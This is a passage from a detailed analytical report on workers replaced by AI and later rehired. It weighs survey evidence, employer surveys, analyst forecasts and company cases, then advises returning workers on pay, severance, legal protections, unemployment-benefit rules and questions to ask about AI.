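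SHL's results have a similar age pattern, with 24% of workers aged 18 to 24 reporting a rebound compared with 16% of the whole sample. One would expect this if false answers were inflating the figures, but it would also fit a real effect, because young workers hold many of the entry-level jobs that AI can take over. Either way, young respondents can't be the main source of the high total, because if they made up a tenth of the sample, the rate among everyone older would still be about 15%.

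AI has made false answers harder to detect since Pew's tests. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that used a language model to take surveys as a consistent invented person. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks in 6,000 trials. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, reports that 34% of the people surveyed on the research platform Prolific said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions.

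It isn't clear that AI-generated answers would raise SHL's figure. A program posing as an ordinary office worker might well answer no. A person trying to finish quickly might also answer no, to avoid follow-up questions about the terms of a return. SHL's sample may also have contained more or fewer bad answers than the samples Pew tested, depending on how Propeller Insights removed them.

If 7% of the American respondents had been bogus and all of them had said yes, they would have given 72 of the 197 yes answers. To account for nearly all 197, bogus respondents would have to make up almost a fifth of the sample if they always said yes, or nearly two-fifths if they said yes half the time. Both shares are far above what Pew found in 2020.

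### A check from respondents' friends and family

The survey also allows an indirect test of its headline figure. SmarterArticles reports that 36% of workers aged 18 to 24 said someone close to them had been through a rebound. If 16% of all workers had been through one, and each of these young respondents had ten working friends and relatives close enough to mention it, about 83% of them should have known of at least one case (1 − 0.84¹⁰). Under the same assumption about contacts, a result of 36% would imply that about 4.4% of workers had been through a rebound.

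The calculation is rough. Respondents may have had only two or three people in mind, which would make 36% consistent with 16%. Rebounds may also cluster in certain workplaces and families, and some people don't tell their friends that they lost a job. But if the true rate were as high as one in six, most young workers would probably know someone it had happened to.

### What respondents may have meant by "replaced by AI"

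Many people could have honestly answered yes without losing a job to AI. A call-center worker might say yes if a chatbot took over the night shift and the company later gave the shift back. So might a freelance translator whose client switched to software for two months, then returned. Both workers lost income and might reasonably say they were replaced. Neither would appear in Challenger's count, and official layoff figures would probably miss both.

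The question may have been even broader. If its wording resembled SmarterArticles' paraphrase, "laid off or replaced by AI", a respondent reading quickly could have counted any layoff followed by an offer to return, even one unrelated to AI.

Layoffs of that kind are very common in the United States. *Recall and Unemployment* (Fujita and Moscarini, 2017) used household survey data from 1990 to 2013 and found that more than 40% of workers who became unemployed after leaving a job went back to the same employer. Factories make temporary layoffs when orders fall, and schools and hotels make them every year. In April 2020, about 18 million Americans were on temporary layoff because of the pandemic. Only the exact wording of SHL's question would show whether it covered such layoffs and whether it set a time limit. If it covered them and set no limit, a rate of 19.1% would not be surprising.

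Even respondents who had clearly lost a job might be wrong about the cause. Workers usually know what a manager said and may infer the rest from what the company was doing at the time. If an employer bought an AI system in March and cut 20 jobs in May because a large customer had left, some of the 20 will probably blame AI. Public worry about AI encourages this explanation. TNW cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% of Americans worried that AI would put someone in their household out of work.

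Employers' explanations aren't a reliable check either. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating, and workers will repeat the reason it gives them. Challenger's count and SHL's survey can both include the same cut wrongly blamed on AI, so agreement between them would not prove that AI was the cause. The opposite error is also possible, when a company automates a job and tells the worker only that it is reorganizing.

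In a 2025 SHRM survey of 20,262 American workers, most respondents put their chance of losing their current job to automation or generative AI within five years at 10% or less. Such low estimates would be odd if AI had already replaced at least a fifth of the workforce, although the survey took place a year before SHL's and its respondents were concentrated in certain occupations.

### Leaving out people without jobs

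SHL's decision to survey only people with jobs hardly affects the headline figure. The rate for the whole labor force would be 18.3% instead of 19.1% if none of the 6.9 million unemployed Americans had been through a rebound, and 22.3% if all of them had. Including people who had given up looking for work would change it a little more.

### How the explanations add up

The gap may have more than one explanation. On the generous assumptions above, quiet cuts would account for 18 of the 197 Americans, and bogus respondents at the highest rate Pew found in 2020 would account for another 72. That leaves 107 people, or about one in ten of those surveyed. In Pew's youngest group, 12% claimed to operate submarines. If bogus respondents made up the same share of the SHL sample, 56 people would remain.

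Respondents who read the question loosely could easily account for the rest. One American worker in ten could quite plausibly have lost some work to software, or been laid off in the ordinary way, and later heard from the same employer. That is much more plausible than one in five having lost their jobs to AI and then been asked back.

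## What employers' surveys and company cases show

Employers know which jobs they eliminated and which they later restored, so surveys of managers avoid some of the problems of asking workers whether AI replaced them. Two surveys of American managers suggest that about a third of employers that cut jobs because of AI have since restored some of them. In another survey, the share was more than two-thirds. But all three surveys count organizations and roles rather than returning workers.

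### How many employers restored jobs

In July 2026, the staffing firm Robert Half reported that 32% of US hiring managers whose organizations had cut jobs because of AI said those organizations had since reinstated the same or similar roles. Robert Half's surveys tend to be large. *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring in second half* (2026), for example, draws on an independent research firm's April survey of more than 2,000 US hiring managers. But only managers whose organizations had made AI-related cuts could answer the question about reinstated roles, and they may be a small part of the sample. In an October 2025 Gartner survey cited by TechSpot, only 20% of 321 customer service leaders had reduced headcount because of AI. If the same share applied to 2,000 hiring managers, about 400 could have answered, and the margin of error would be about 4.6 points.

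*The AI hiring paradox*, an article on Robert Half's website, also reports that 3 in 10 employers eliminated positions after adopting AI and later restored them. TechSpot gives the figure as 29% of surveyed companies. The 29% is almost certainly a share of the employers that made cuts, although both descriptions literally refer to all employers. If only 32% of the employers that made cuts restored any jobs, about nine in ten employers would have had to cut jobs because of AI for 29% of all employers to have restored them.

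The firm found much the same in Canada. According to Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*, Robert Half surveyed 1,365 Canadian hiring managers and found that 34% of employers that had cut jobs during early AI adoption had restored those positions or very similar ones. The company calls these "AI correction hires". Robert Half earns money by finding staff for employers, so it benefits from the belief that companies have cut too deeply.

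Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) also gives a figure of 32%. That was the share that had needed to rehire staff among organizations that had made redundancies because they expected AI to save money. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed 300 American HR managers in September 2025.

The exact match with Robert Half's figure is partly luck, because far fewer than 300 people must have answered Orgvue's question about rehiring. Orgvue's earlier international survey of 1,000 senior decision makers, *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), found that 39% had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI. At that rate, about 117 of the 300 HR managers could have answered the rehiring question, and the margin of error would be more than eight percentage points.

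The highest figures come from Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026). Careerminds sells outplacement (help for laid-off workers in finding new jobs) and a product for mapping employees' skills before a restructuring. It surveyed 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. Innovative Human Capital dates the survey to 12 to 14 February 2026. More than three-quarters of respondents said their organizations had laid people off because of AI or other technology. Of the organizations with AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had already rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they cut, and 35.6% had rehired for more than half.

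Together, 68.3% had restored at least a quarter of the roles, more than twice the share of employers that had restored any roles in Robert Half's survey. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since a hiring manager may not know that another department has restored a job, while HR staff usually would. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Robert Half's survey had the larger sample, so its figure of a third is the better estimate for now.

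Careerminds also found that about 70% of the employers that rehired did so within six months, and only 2.1% waited more than a year. The survey was bound to produce a result like this, because employers that had made their layoffs in the previous 12 months had hardly had time to wait longer.

### Regret and reversal

The most widely repeated figure on employers' regrets comes from Forrester, which says that 55% of companies that cut staff in favor of automation regretted it, according to ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring*. In April 2025, Orgvue had reported that 55% of leaders who made employees redundant because of AI admitted to wrong decisions about those redundancies.

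The match may be a coincidence, or Forrester may have taken its figure from Orgvue. ITPro cites both companies as evidence of growing regret, but unless Forrester's figure comes from its own survey, the two figures are only one piece of evidence.

Employers can also regret layoffs without wanting the jobs back. A manager may think the company dismissed the wrong five people but was right to dismiss five. In Careerminds' survey, 41.2% of HR leaders said they would definitely approach the layoffs differently, and another 50.3% said they would make only selective changes, such as choosing different roles to cut.

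| Survey | Who answered | When | Result and base | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, US | Hiring managers | Published July 2026 | 32% of those whose organizations cut jobs because of AI reported reinstated roles | Staffing and consulting |
| Orgvue, US | 300 HR managers | September 2025 | 32% of organizations that cut jobs to save money with AI had to rehire | Workforce-planning software |
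| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals with recent layoffs | February 2026 | 68.3% of organizations with AI-led layoffs had restored at least a quarter of the roles | Outplacement and skills mapping |
| Orgvue, international | 1,000 senior decision makers | Published April 2025 | 55% of those who cut jobs because of AI admitted wrong decisions | Workforce-planning software |

All three sponsors benefit if employers think AI layoffs need more care or more hiring. None has an obvious reason to publicize layoffs that went well.

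### Restored roles and returning people

None of these surveys shows how many dismissed workers went back. Careerminds puts its results on rehiring speed under a heading about "laid-off employees", but the results are about employers rehiring for eliminated roles.

Personnel records are better evidence on this point. In *Layoff Boomerangs*, the workforce-analytics firm Visier examined records for 2.4 million employees at 142 large organizations worldwide. About 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same company, on average just under six months after they left. High performers returned at more than twice the rate of other employees, and managers returned more often than non-managers.

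Visier's data cover layoffs for any reason, so they don't give a rehiring rate for AI layoffs. They also leave out people who declined an offer to return. But they don't depend on anyone's memory or understanding of a survey question. Visier sells software for this kind of analysis and encourages companies to track their own rehiring rates, so it has some reason to stress the costs of layoffs that companies later reverse.

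Visier's rate is far below the 40% or more that Fujita and Moscarini found among workers who became unemployed. Their study used the Survey of Income and Program Participation, in which the US Census Bureau interviews the same households repeatedly over several years. The repeated interviews showed whether a person's next job was with the old employer or a new one.

The two rates differ so much largely because they describe different groups. Fujita and Moscarini included workers on temporary layoff, who usually expect to return. Workers who did not expect to return did so much less often. Their study also left out people who moved straight to another job, while Visier counted everyone a company had laid off.

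An employer that replaces someone with AI normally intends the change to be permanent, so Visier's 5.3% is the closer comparison. At that rate, a company that laid off 100 people would take back about five of them. The rate could be higher for AI layoffs if employers misjudge them more often than other layoffs, but no published data show how much higher. SHL's 19.1% doesn't show this either, because it is a share of all workers.

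### What Forrester and Gartner predict

Press accounts often mix the survey results with forecasts from Forrester and Gartner, two firms that sell research and advice to companies. Both have made predictions about AI layoffs without publishing the calculations behind them.

Forrester forecast in *Predictions 2026*, published in late 2025, that employers would reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs. It raised this to "over half" in a later announcement, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*. Forrester still expects AI to eliminate many jobs, and said in the same announcement that AI could account for 6% of US job losses, or 10.4 million roles, by 2030.

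Gartner has made two forecasts that journalists sometimes treat as one. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles by 2027. Gartner first published the other forecast, about employees, in June and changed it over the following months.

| Forecast | Published | What it counts | Share | Deadline |
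|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester | Late 2025 | Layoffs attributed to AI | Half | 2027, according to Careerminds |
| Gartner | February 2026 | Companies that attributed job cuts to AI | 50% | 2027 |
| Gartner | June 2026 | Employees displaced by AI | Up to 30% | 2029 |
| Gartner | October 2026 | Employees terminated and replaced by AI | 30% | 2029 |

Gartner's forecast about companies could come true with very little rehiring. If half of all companies each restored one job in ten, the forecast would be correct even though 95% of the jobs were still gone.

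The forecast about employees became stronger between June and October. If employers rehired 5%, a forecast of "up to 30%" would be correct, but one of "30%" would be wrong. In September, Gartner wrote that the 30% "will need to be rehired", which isn't quite a prediction that employers will rehire them. The October headline does predict rehiring, but only if organizations don't overhaul their workforce planning.

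Gartner's full October announcement doesn't explain where the 30% comes from. It cites a July survey of 297 heads of HR, but that survey was about the quality of workforce planning, for which Gartner was introducing a new method. Only 19% of the organizations had planning practices that Gartner considered effective.

It is also unclear whether Gartner means that the same people will return. It forecasts that "employees" will be "rehired," but introduces the June version of the forecast by saying that many "roles" may need to be rehired. The forecast is much more plausible if it refers to roles, because a forecast about people would imply a rate of return almost six times the one Visier found for layoffs in general.

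Careerminds' results give a rough check on the second reading. If the organizations in its two groups restored the smallest share of roles their answers allow, and the rest restored none, the average organization restored about 26% of the roles it cut (0.327 × 25% + 0.356 × 50%). With the largest shares the answers allow, the average is about 60%. If Careerminds' results are right, employers may have restored 30% of the roles before Gartner made its forecast. If Robert Half's are closer to the truth, 30% by 2029 looks high, because two-thirds of the employers that made cuts had restored nothing by mid-2026.

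### Whether rehiring costs more or less

Forrester expects many of the restored jobs to pay less, while Gartner expects rehiring to cost more. Both can be right, because Gartner is mainly referring to employers' total costs. In its September announcement, Gartner attributes the higher cost to recruitment, training and onboarding in a market where companies compete for scarce workers.

For example, suppose a company eliminates a $60,000 job and later hires someone new for $50,000. If finding and training that person costs $15,000, the company spends $65,000 in the first year. It spends more than before, as Gartner expects, even though the new worker earns less, as Forrester expects.

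Gartner and Forrester seem to disagree about the labor market. If skilled workers are as scarce as Gartner says, employers will usually have to offer higher wages too. Forrester thinks many employers will avoid this by hiring in countries with lower wages.

Visier has the only direct evidence on what returning workers earn. Employees who came back after a layoff received an average raise of 5%, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed. On a salary of $60,000, the difference would be $1,800 a year. This supports the idea that returning workers cost somewhat more, but the gap is small. High performers were also more likely to return, and they might have earned larger raises anyway. The figure also excludes workers who refused an offer, some of whom may have done so because the pay was too low.

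Careerminds' results support Gartner on total costs. In its survey, 30.9% of organizations spent more on rehiring than they had saved by cutting the jobs, 42.4% broke even, and 26.7% came out ahead. These are HR professionals' own estimates, and Careerminds exaggerates them in a heading that says the redundancies cost 75% of organizations more than they saved. The share is close to 75% only if it includes the organizations that broke even.

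Forrester's prediction about lower pay has less evidence behind it. ITPro reports one of Forrester's examples, Amazon's checkout-free shops, where workers in India did much of the work that customers thought was automated. Amazon has disputed this, saying the workers mainly labeled data to improve the system. Either way, the example shows that companies may use cheap labor behind an AI product, but not that an employer dismissed people and then restored their jobs at lower pay.

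TNW nevertheless presented the prediction as already happening, in a headline that said employers were rehiring the people AI had replaced "and paying them less to come back". But Visier's data point to slightly higher pay for workers who return to their old employer.

### Ford, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Ford and Klarna are the best-known examples of the "AI boomerang", but neither company simply called back the workers it had dismissed.

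Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations, as Bussewitz reports. The promoted engineers had never left Ford, and some of the new hires may have come from other carmakers or suppliers, so the 350 isn't a count of returning workers and doesn't belong in a total of reversed AI layoffs. Ford may also have made these changes over a long period before the June announcement.

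Ford did not give up on AI either. In a statement to Bussewitz, the company called it "an important part of our quality gains", along with technical expertise. The case is good evidence that Ford had relied too much on software for this work and needed more experienced engineers alongside it.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, introduced an AI customer service assistant in early 2024 and said it was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 it began recruiting human agents again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg News that relying on the chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. He wanted customers always to be able to reach a person, and described flexible work, similar to driving for Uber, in which students and people in rural areas could answer questions from home.

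Klarna had shrunk mostly by not replacing employees who left, and outside contractors had employed many of its customer service agents, so there were few dismissed Klarna employees to call back. The new positions were also a different kind of job. Careerminds, which notes that Klarna's headcount had fallen from 5,500 to 3,400, nevertheless describes the company as rehiring for the roles it had cut.

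Klarna also kept shrinking after it resumed hiring customer service agents. In November 2025 it reported fewer than 3,000 employees and said its AI assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents. The company had decided it needed some people in the role, but it was automating more of the work than before.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia came closer to AI rebounding in SHL's sense. In 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated phone system, then reversed the decision within weeks. Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire* includes the case among employers' second thoughts about AI. The bank admitted that it had misjudged whether it needed the jobs and let the affected employees choose whether to stay. The reversal kept the same jobs open to the same people, but it came so quickly that some of them may never have left.

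### What reversals show about AI

An employer can restore a job for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. In Robert Half's American survey, the managers whose organizations had reinstated roles gave these reasons, and could choose more than one:

| Reason for reinstating roles | Share |
|---|---|
| The roles required institutional knowledge | 40% |
| The roles involved managing relationships | 39% |
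| Demand had increased | 39% |
| AI needed more human oversight than expected | 38% |

Increased demand was as common a reason as most of the others. A company that automates a third of its billing work and then doubles its customers will need more billing staff even if the software works perfectly. The Canadian managers gave similar answers, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise*, and 37% said their teams hadn't fully or consistently adopted the AI tools. Some of those tools might have done the work if people had used them properly.

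In other cases, companies cut jobs without having an AI system to do the work. In PropertyCasualty360's *AI layoff regret is surging but will employees return* (2026), Forrester analyst J. P. Gownder says that when Forrester asks companies whether they have a mature AI application ready to take over the jobs they are cutting, nine times out of ten they don't and haven't started building one. This is his impression from conversations with companies, so the exact proportion shouldn't be given much weight. Similarly, in Orgvue's survey, 23% of companies that had made layoffs said they had relied on general assumptions about AI's abilities instead of analyzing particular roles. When such a company restores a job, it is correcting a bad plan, and the reversal is very little evidence of whether AI could do the work.

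Employers that did use AI reported mixed results, though most had at least some success. In Careerminds' survey, 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, and another 66.1% said it had successfully replaced some of them. Only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved. The most common disappointment, reported by 54.6% of companies, was that the technology needed more human oversight than expected.

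That is evidence of AI's limits, but it applies to the systems employers were using at the time. Careerminds' respondents described layoffs from February 2025 to February 2026, and Orgvue's had already rehired by September 2025. Klarna changed course after its experience with an assistant from early 2024. AI models have improved quickly since then, and a job that an employer restored in 2025 because the software made too many mistakes may be much easier to automate now.

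Better models should reduce the need for checking, and they may take on more work that depends on institutional knowledge if employers give them access to the right records. They will do less to change the minds of customers who want to deal with a person they know, so some reasons for keeping people will remain.

The rate of reversal could therefore fall as the technology improves, or rise for a time if better models lead employers to attempt more ambitious cuts. It is too early to tell from the surveys which will happen, because employers that cut jobs in the autumn of 2026 have had little time to find out whether they need to restore them.

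## How a worker asked back can weigh the offer

A worker asked back has to decide how much the job should now pay, what should happen if the employer cuts it again, and what part AI will play in it. Respondents to SHL's survey most often chose conditions on these three matters. It helps to consider them together, because a raise is worth less if the job may not last.

### Pay

A returning worker's main advantage is knowledge the employer has lost, some of it about work that never appeared in a job description. Betsy Summers, a Forrester analyst, told Bussewitz that companies replacing people with AI often overlook work such as holding impromptu meetings and maintaining trust within a team. Before discussing pay, the worker can ask former colleagues what has gone wrong since the layoff. An employer that has lost two customers over billing errors, for example, will find it hard to justify offering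 the old pay for the billing job.

Rehiring also saves money. *The generative mechanism of workplace boomerang behavior* (2026), a study of why people return to former employers, lists lower hiring risks and onboarding costs among the advantages. If recruiting and training an outsider would cost $15,000, the employer could pay a former employee a $10,000 signing bonus and still save $5,000. A bonus may be easier to win than a raise of the same size because the employer pays it only once. The worker also keeps it if the job ends early, unless the offer letter requires repayment.

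This advantage is greatest while work is piling up and nobody else can do it. It shrinks once a colleague has learned the job or the employer has found other candidates, so it helps to ask early how soon the company needs someone.

Brooks Holtom, a professor of management at Georgetown University, suggested to Bussewitz that returning workers propose a bigger job. At a retail company, for example, a worker could audit the chatbot's conversations with customers and recommend improvements. A new job description gives the employer a reason to pay more without admitting that it undervalued the old job.

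An unemployed worker with rent to pay has much less leverage, especially when few companies are hiring. SHL surveyed only people with jobs, who were freer to be demanding, so unemployed workers might settle for less than the survey suggests. The employer may also be able to hire abroad, as Forrester expects many to do, though work that requires a local license or regular visits to customers is harder to move overseas.

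Employers can misjudge their own position too. *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (Colacurcio, 2026) describes such a mistake at Syndio, the technology company Colacurcio runs. In May 2026 Syndio cut some jobs and gave people in other jobs more responsibility and a quota, assuming they would stay because work was hard to find. Several resigned within a few months. In August the company rehired Jonathan Vidales, a labor economist it had laid off after five years. Vidales had applied for a new opening, so this was not AI rebounding in SHL's sense. But the resignations show that some people will leave even in a market that favors employers.

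A worker can start from Visier's finding that laid-off employees who returned got an average raise of 5%, or $4,000 on a salary of $80,000. A worker who wants 20% is asking for four times that average and will need a strong case.

### Guarantees of job security

In the United States, a manager's promise that a job is safe usually has little legal force. An employer can dismiss a worker who has no written contract or fixed term "for good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all" (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2001). This rule, called employment at will, is the default in every state except Montana and also lets employers change the terms of a job without notice, according to Justia's *At-Will Employment & Relevant Legal Implications*. Employers can't dismiss people for reasons such as their race or religion, but replacing someone with software is not illegal in itself.

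A spoken promise can sometimes have legal force. J. J. Keller's *At Will Employment*, a guide for employers, says most states recognize implied contracts, which can arise when a hiring official tells a worker that the job will continue as long as performance is adequate. But the worker would have to prove what the official said. Courts have often accepted a genuine staff reduction as a good reason for dismissal, so a promise about performance may not help someone whose job the company has automated.

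Signing an offer letter can also undo a spoken guarantee. If a worker has signed a document agreeing to at-will employment, the legal publisher Nolo writes, "that's probably the end of the story". Many standard offer letters include such an agreement and a clause canceling any earlier promises.

A written guarantee can be a fixed term, severance pay or a notice period. Holtom recommends asking for a one-year renewable contract with a buyout clause, which requires the employer to pay the worker if it ends the job early. Not every employer will agree. LegalZoom's *Understanding At-Will Employment*, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, notes that American companies typically negotiate individual contracts with high-level employees. Other workers may have more success asking the employer to add a paragraph about severance to the offer letter.

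The next table shows what each form would pay in a job with an $88,000 salary. It assumes the buyout equals the pay remaining on a one-year contract.

| Employer ends the job after | Buyout | Six months' severance | Three months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $58,667 | $44,000 | $22,000 |
| 11 months | $7,333 | $44,000 | $22,000 |
| 13 months | Nothing without a renewal | $44,000 | $22,000 |

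The buyout loses value every month, and an employer that plans to try automation again can wait for the contract to expire. Holtom's advice therefore works best for a worker who mainly fears a quick reversal, or who can also get the employer to give several months' warning if it won't renew. Severance protects the worker for as long as the clause is in force.

Notice pays less in this example, but it gives the worker time to look for another job while still employed. Federal law requires 60 days' notice only for plant closings and mass layoffs at larger employers, so it wouldn't help a worker laid off individually.

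The condition for severance matters as much as the amount. If severance is due only when "AI replaces the employee", the employer can describe the next cut as a restructuring and pay nothing. A safer clause requires payment if the employer ends the job for any reason other than serious misconduct, and defines serious misconduct. Even with a well-written clause, the worker can be paid only if the employer has the money.

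### An illustrative example

In an example with invented figures, a worker can take a safe job at $80,000 or return to the old employer at $88,000. The worker estimates a 25% chance of being dismissed again and expects that to cost five months' pay, or $36,667. The expected loss is a quarter of that, $9,167, which is more than the extra $8,000 in salary.

Now suppose the employer guarantees six months' severance in writing. The payment would be $44,000, and a 25% chance of receiving it adds $11,000 to the expected value of returning. Returning is then better by $9,833.

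| Salary on return | Chance of dismissal | Severance | Raise | Expected loss | Expected severance | Compared with the safe job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $88,000 | 25% | None | $8,000 | $9,167 | $0 | $1,167 worse |
| $88,000 | 25% | Three months | $8,000 | $9,167 | $5,500 | $4,333 better |
| $88,000 | 25% | Six months | $8,000 | $9,167 | $11,000 | $9,833 better |
| $96,000 | 25% | None | $16,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $6,000 better |
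| $88,000 | 15% | None | $8,000 | $5,500 | $0 | $2,500 better |

At this level of risk, six months' severance is worth more to the worker than doubling the raise, and it may cost the employer less. An employer that sees a 5% chance of cutting the job again would expect the guarantee to cost $2,200, compared with $8,000 a year for the extra raise. An employer that expects to cut the job would find the same guarantee expensive. A refusal is therefore some evidence that the employer expects to cut the job, although the company may just have a policy against individual terms.

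The 25% is a guess, because no published figures show how often employers dismiss returning workers a second time. Without severance, the two jobs are equally good when the chance of dismissal is about 22% ($8,000 ÷ $36,667), so the worker only needs to judge whether the risk is clearly above or below that.

The calculation covers one year and assumes that any dismissal comes at the end of it, after the worker has collected the full raise. It leaves out taxes and unemployment benefits. Benefits of $500 a week during the five months would make returning without severance better by about $1,500. If the "safe" job had a 5% chance of ending the same way, returning would be better by $500. Without a guarantee, the choice is close enough that small changes could reverse it.

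An average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome would be. Someone with no savings might lose their home after five months without pay, so they could sensibly choose the safe job even if returning had an expected value a few thousand dollars higher.

### Old severance, seniority and benefits

A worker who received severance should reread the agreement before accepting an offer to return. American law generally doesn't require private employers to pay severance, so the terms depend mostly on the agreement or the company's plan. Some agreements and plans stop the payments, or require the worker to return part of the money, if the company rehires the worker early. Federal employees who accept a voluntary buyout and take another federal job within five years generally have to repay the full amount.

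Suppose a worker earning $80,000 received 12 weeks' severance, or $18,462, and went back after six weeks. Repaying half would cost $9,231, more than the first year's raise in the example above. The worker can ask the employer to waive repayment in the new offer.

The offer should also state whether earlier years of service still count. If a company pays one week of severance for each year worked, a worker with eight years' service would be due eight weeks' pay on the first day back if those years count, and nothing if they don't. Vacation often depends on length of service too.

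Federal law usually lets a worker who returns within five years keep credit for earlier service toward vesting, the point at which the employer's retirement contributions belong to the worker permanently. The worker may have to wait up to 90 days for health coverage to restart, particularly after an absence of 13 weeks or more.

Family and medical leave is easier to overlook. The federal Family and Medical Leave Act counts earlier months with the same employer, but it also requires 1,250 hours of work in the previous 12 months. A worker who returns to a 40-hour week after six months away would not reach that total for a little over seven months. Someone expecting a baby or planning surgery may want to ask the employer to promise leave sooner.

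### Refusing an offer while receiving unemployment benefits

An unemployed worker who turns down an offer can lose their benefits. States require people who receive benefits to accept suitable work. *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Suitable Work Definitions*, by the National Employment Law Project (NELP), an American workers' rights organization, describes this as work comparable to the person's previous job in pay, hours or other conditions and in line with local standards. The old job at the old salary will often fit this description.

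The rules on refusing a job offer while receiving unemployment benefits differ by state. The Nebraska Department of Labor says that people who refuse a comparable job at comparable wages and hours "will be disqualified from benefits", and that workers on temporary layoff must go back when their employer calls. In Illinois, refusing a former employer's suitable offer without good cause may end benefits. The Illinois Department of Employment Security's *Refusal To Return to Work* lists factors including earlier earnings, the length of unemployment and the distance to the job. The Washington State Employment Security Department tells employers that the pay, hours and conditions they offer former employees need to be similar to those offered before.

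A worker who refuses a large pay cut is therefore in a much stronger position than one who refuses the old salary because the employer won't raise it. The State of Connecticut's *Can I receive unemployment if I refused work?* also considers whether pay and conditions are much worse than in similar work. Neither Connecticut nor Illinois lists a missing job guarantee or a lack of openness about AI among its main factors, although neither list is exhaustive. Workers who insist on the conditions that SHL's respondents wanted could lose their benefits.

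An employer may report that a worker who is only negotiating has turned the job down. It is safer to get the offer in writing, reply in writing that it is still under consideration, and ask the state agency how it would treat a refusal. A worker who disagrees with the agency's decision can appeal, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Getting Back to Work* from 2020, when many employers were recalling staff during the pandemic.

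### Returning to a job in the UK

British workers have more legal protection, but a gap in employment can reset it. Statutory redundancy pay requires two years' continuous service, and someone who received it after the first dismissal needs two more years to qualify again. Protection against ordinary unfair dismissal also takes two years, but this is due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027. Until then, a returning worker may be nearly as easy to dismiss as an American one, apart from a short statutory notice period. An employer can agree to count earlier service toward its own benefits, such as redundancy pay above the legal minimum, and the worker should ask for this in the contract. Refusing a job without good reason can reduce Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people with low incomes or no work. Northern Ireland has its own employment law.

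### What to ask about AI

The worker needs to know what the AI does now and what would lead the employer to rely on it more. SmarterArticles suggests several questions an employer should be able to answer, including how often the system makes mistakes and what happens to the job if it improves. A worker could ask:

- **Why did the company bring the job back?** If customers wanted to deal with a person, better software may not change their minds. If the software made too many mistakes, the next version may not.
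- **Which tasks does the AI do, and which does it pass to people?** An old job title can hide a very different job. A customer service agent may return to find that the chatbot handles all the easy calls and leaves only the angry customers.
- **Who checks the AI's work, and who is responsible for its mistakes?** Someone who has to approve 200 automated decisions a day may take the blame for errors that nobody would have had time to find.
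- **Will the company use the worker's corrections to improve the system?** If so, the worker may be helping to automate the job again.
- **What would make the company cut the job?** A manager may not know, but a specific answer, such as an error rate below 2%, is more useful than general reassurance.

Becoming the last check on quality, as Holtom advises, may justify a raise today, but the company will need less checking as the AI improves. A worker who takes that role should try to keep other duties, such as dealing with important customers, or ask for more severance. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that returning workers can also ask for training and a clear idea of how their careers could develop at the company.

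State AI laws offer only limited help. Careerminds' *Survey* (2026), a report on American workers' views of AI, calls the current protections "a patchwork". Its example is Illinois' HB 3773, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires employers to disclose when they use AI in hiring or other employment decisions. The law also prohibits uses of AI that discriminate against protected groups.

California has applied its employment discrimination rules to automated decision systems since October 2025. From January 2027, its privacy rules will require many larger businesses to notify people before using such systems for significant decisions about their jobs. New York asks employers that file notices of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but later postponed it, so workers there may want to check which rules apply.

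Most of these rules concern AI that makes decisions about workers, such as software that ranks applicants or helps choose whom to dismiss. They generally don't require an employer to explain which of a worker's tasks AI will take over. In Careerminds' survey, 32% of workers worried about an algorithm quietly replacing them, more than worried about unfair screening of applications or AI-written performance reviews. A returning worker who wants to know which tasks AI will do will usually have to negotiate for that information, and can ask the employer to attach a list of those tasks to the offer and give notice before changing the list.

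### Broken promises and apologies

Research on broken promises at work helps explain why people want guarantees. Psychologists use the term "psychological contract" for what workers and employers believe they owe each other, whether or not it is written down. Robinson and Rousseau (1994), in *Violating the Psychological Contract*, surveyed 128 graduates of management programs as they finished their studies and again two years later. By then, 54.8% said their employer had violated this contract. Those who reported violations tended to trust their employer less, be less satisfied and be less inclined to stay, and they were more likely to have left. Most workers who lose a job to AI are not recent management graduates, but many probably also believed that good work would keep them employed.

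Later research linked broken promises strongly to lower trust in the organization but only weakly to leaving it. *Psychological Contract Breach and Outcomes* (Topa, Aranda-Carmena and De-Maria, 2022) covers eight earlier reviews, seven of them meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the average correlations between broken promises and trust ranged from −0.53 to −0.36. The average correlations with actually leaving were only 0.05 to 0.13. *The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes* (Zhao, Wayne and colleagues, 2007) also found that broken promises were related to every outcome studied except actual turnover.

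People who feel betrayed by an employer may stay because they need the income or can't find anything better. The same reasons could lead a worker to go back to an employer they no longer trust, which would fit the finding that few of SHL's respondents ruled out returning. But correlations don't prove that broken promises caused the loss of trust, and Topa and colleagues call their conclusions tentative.

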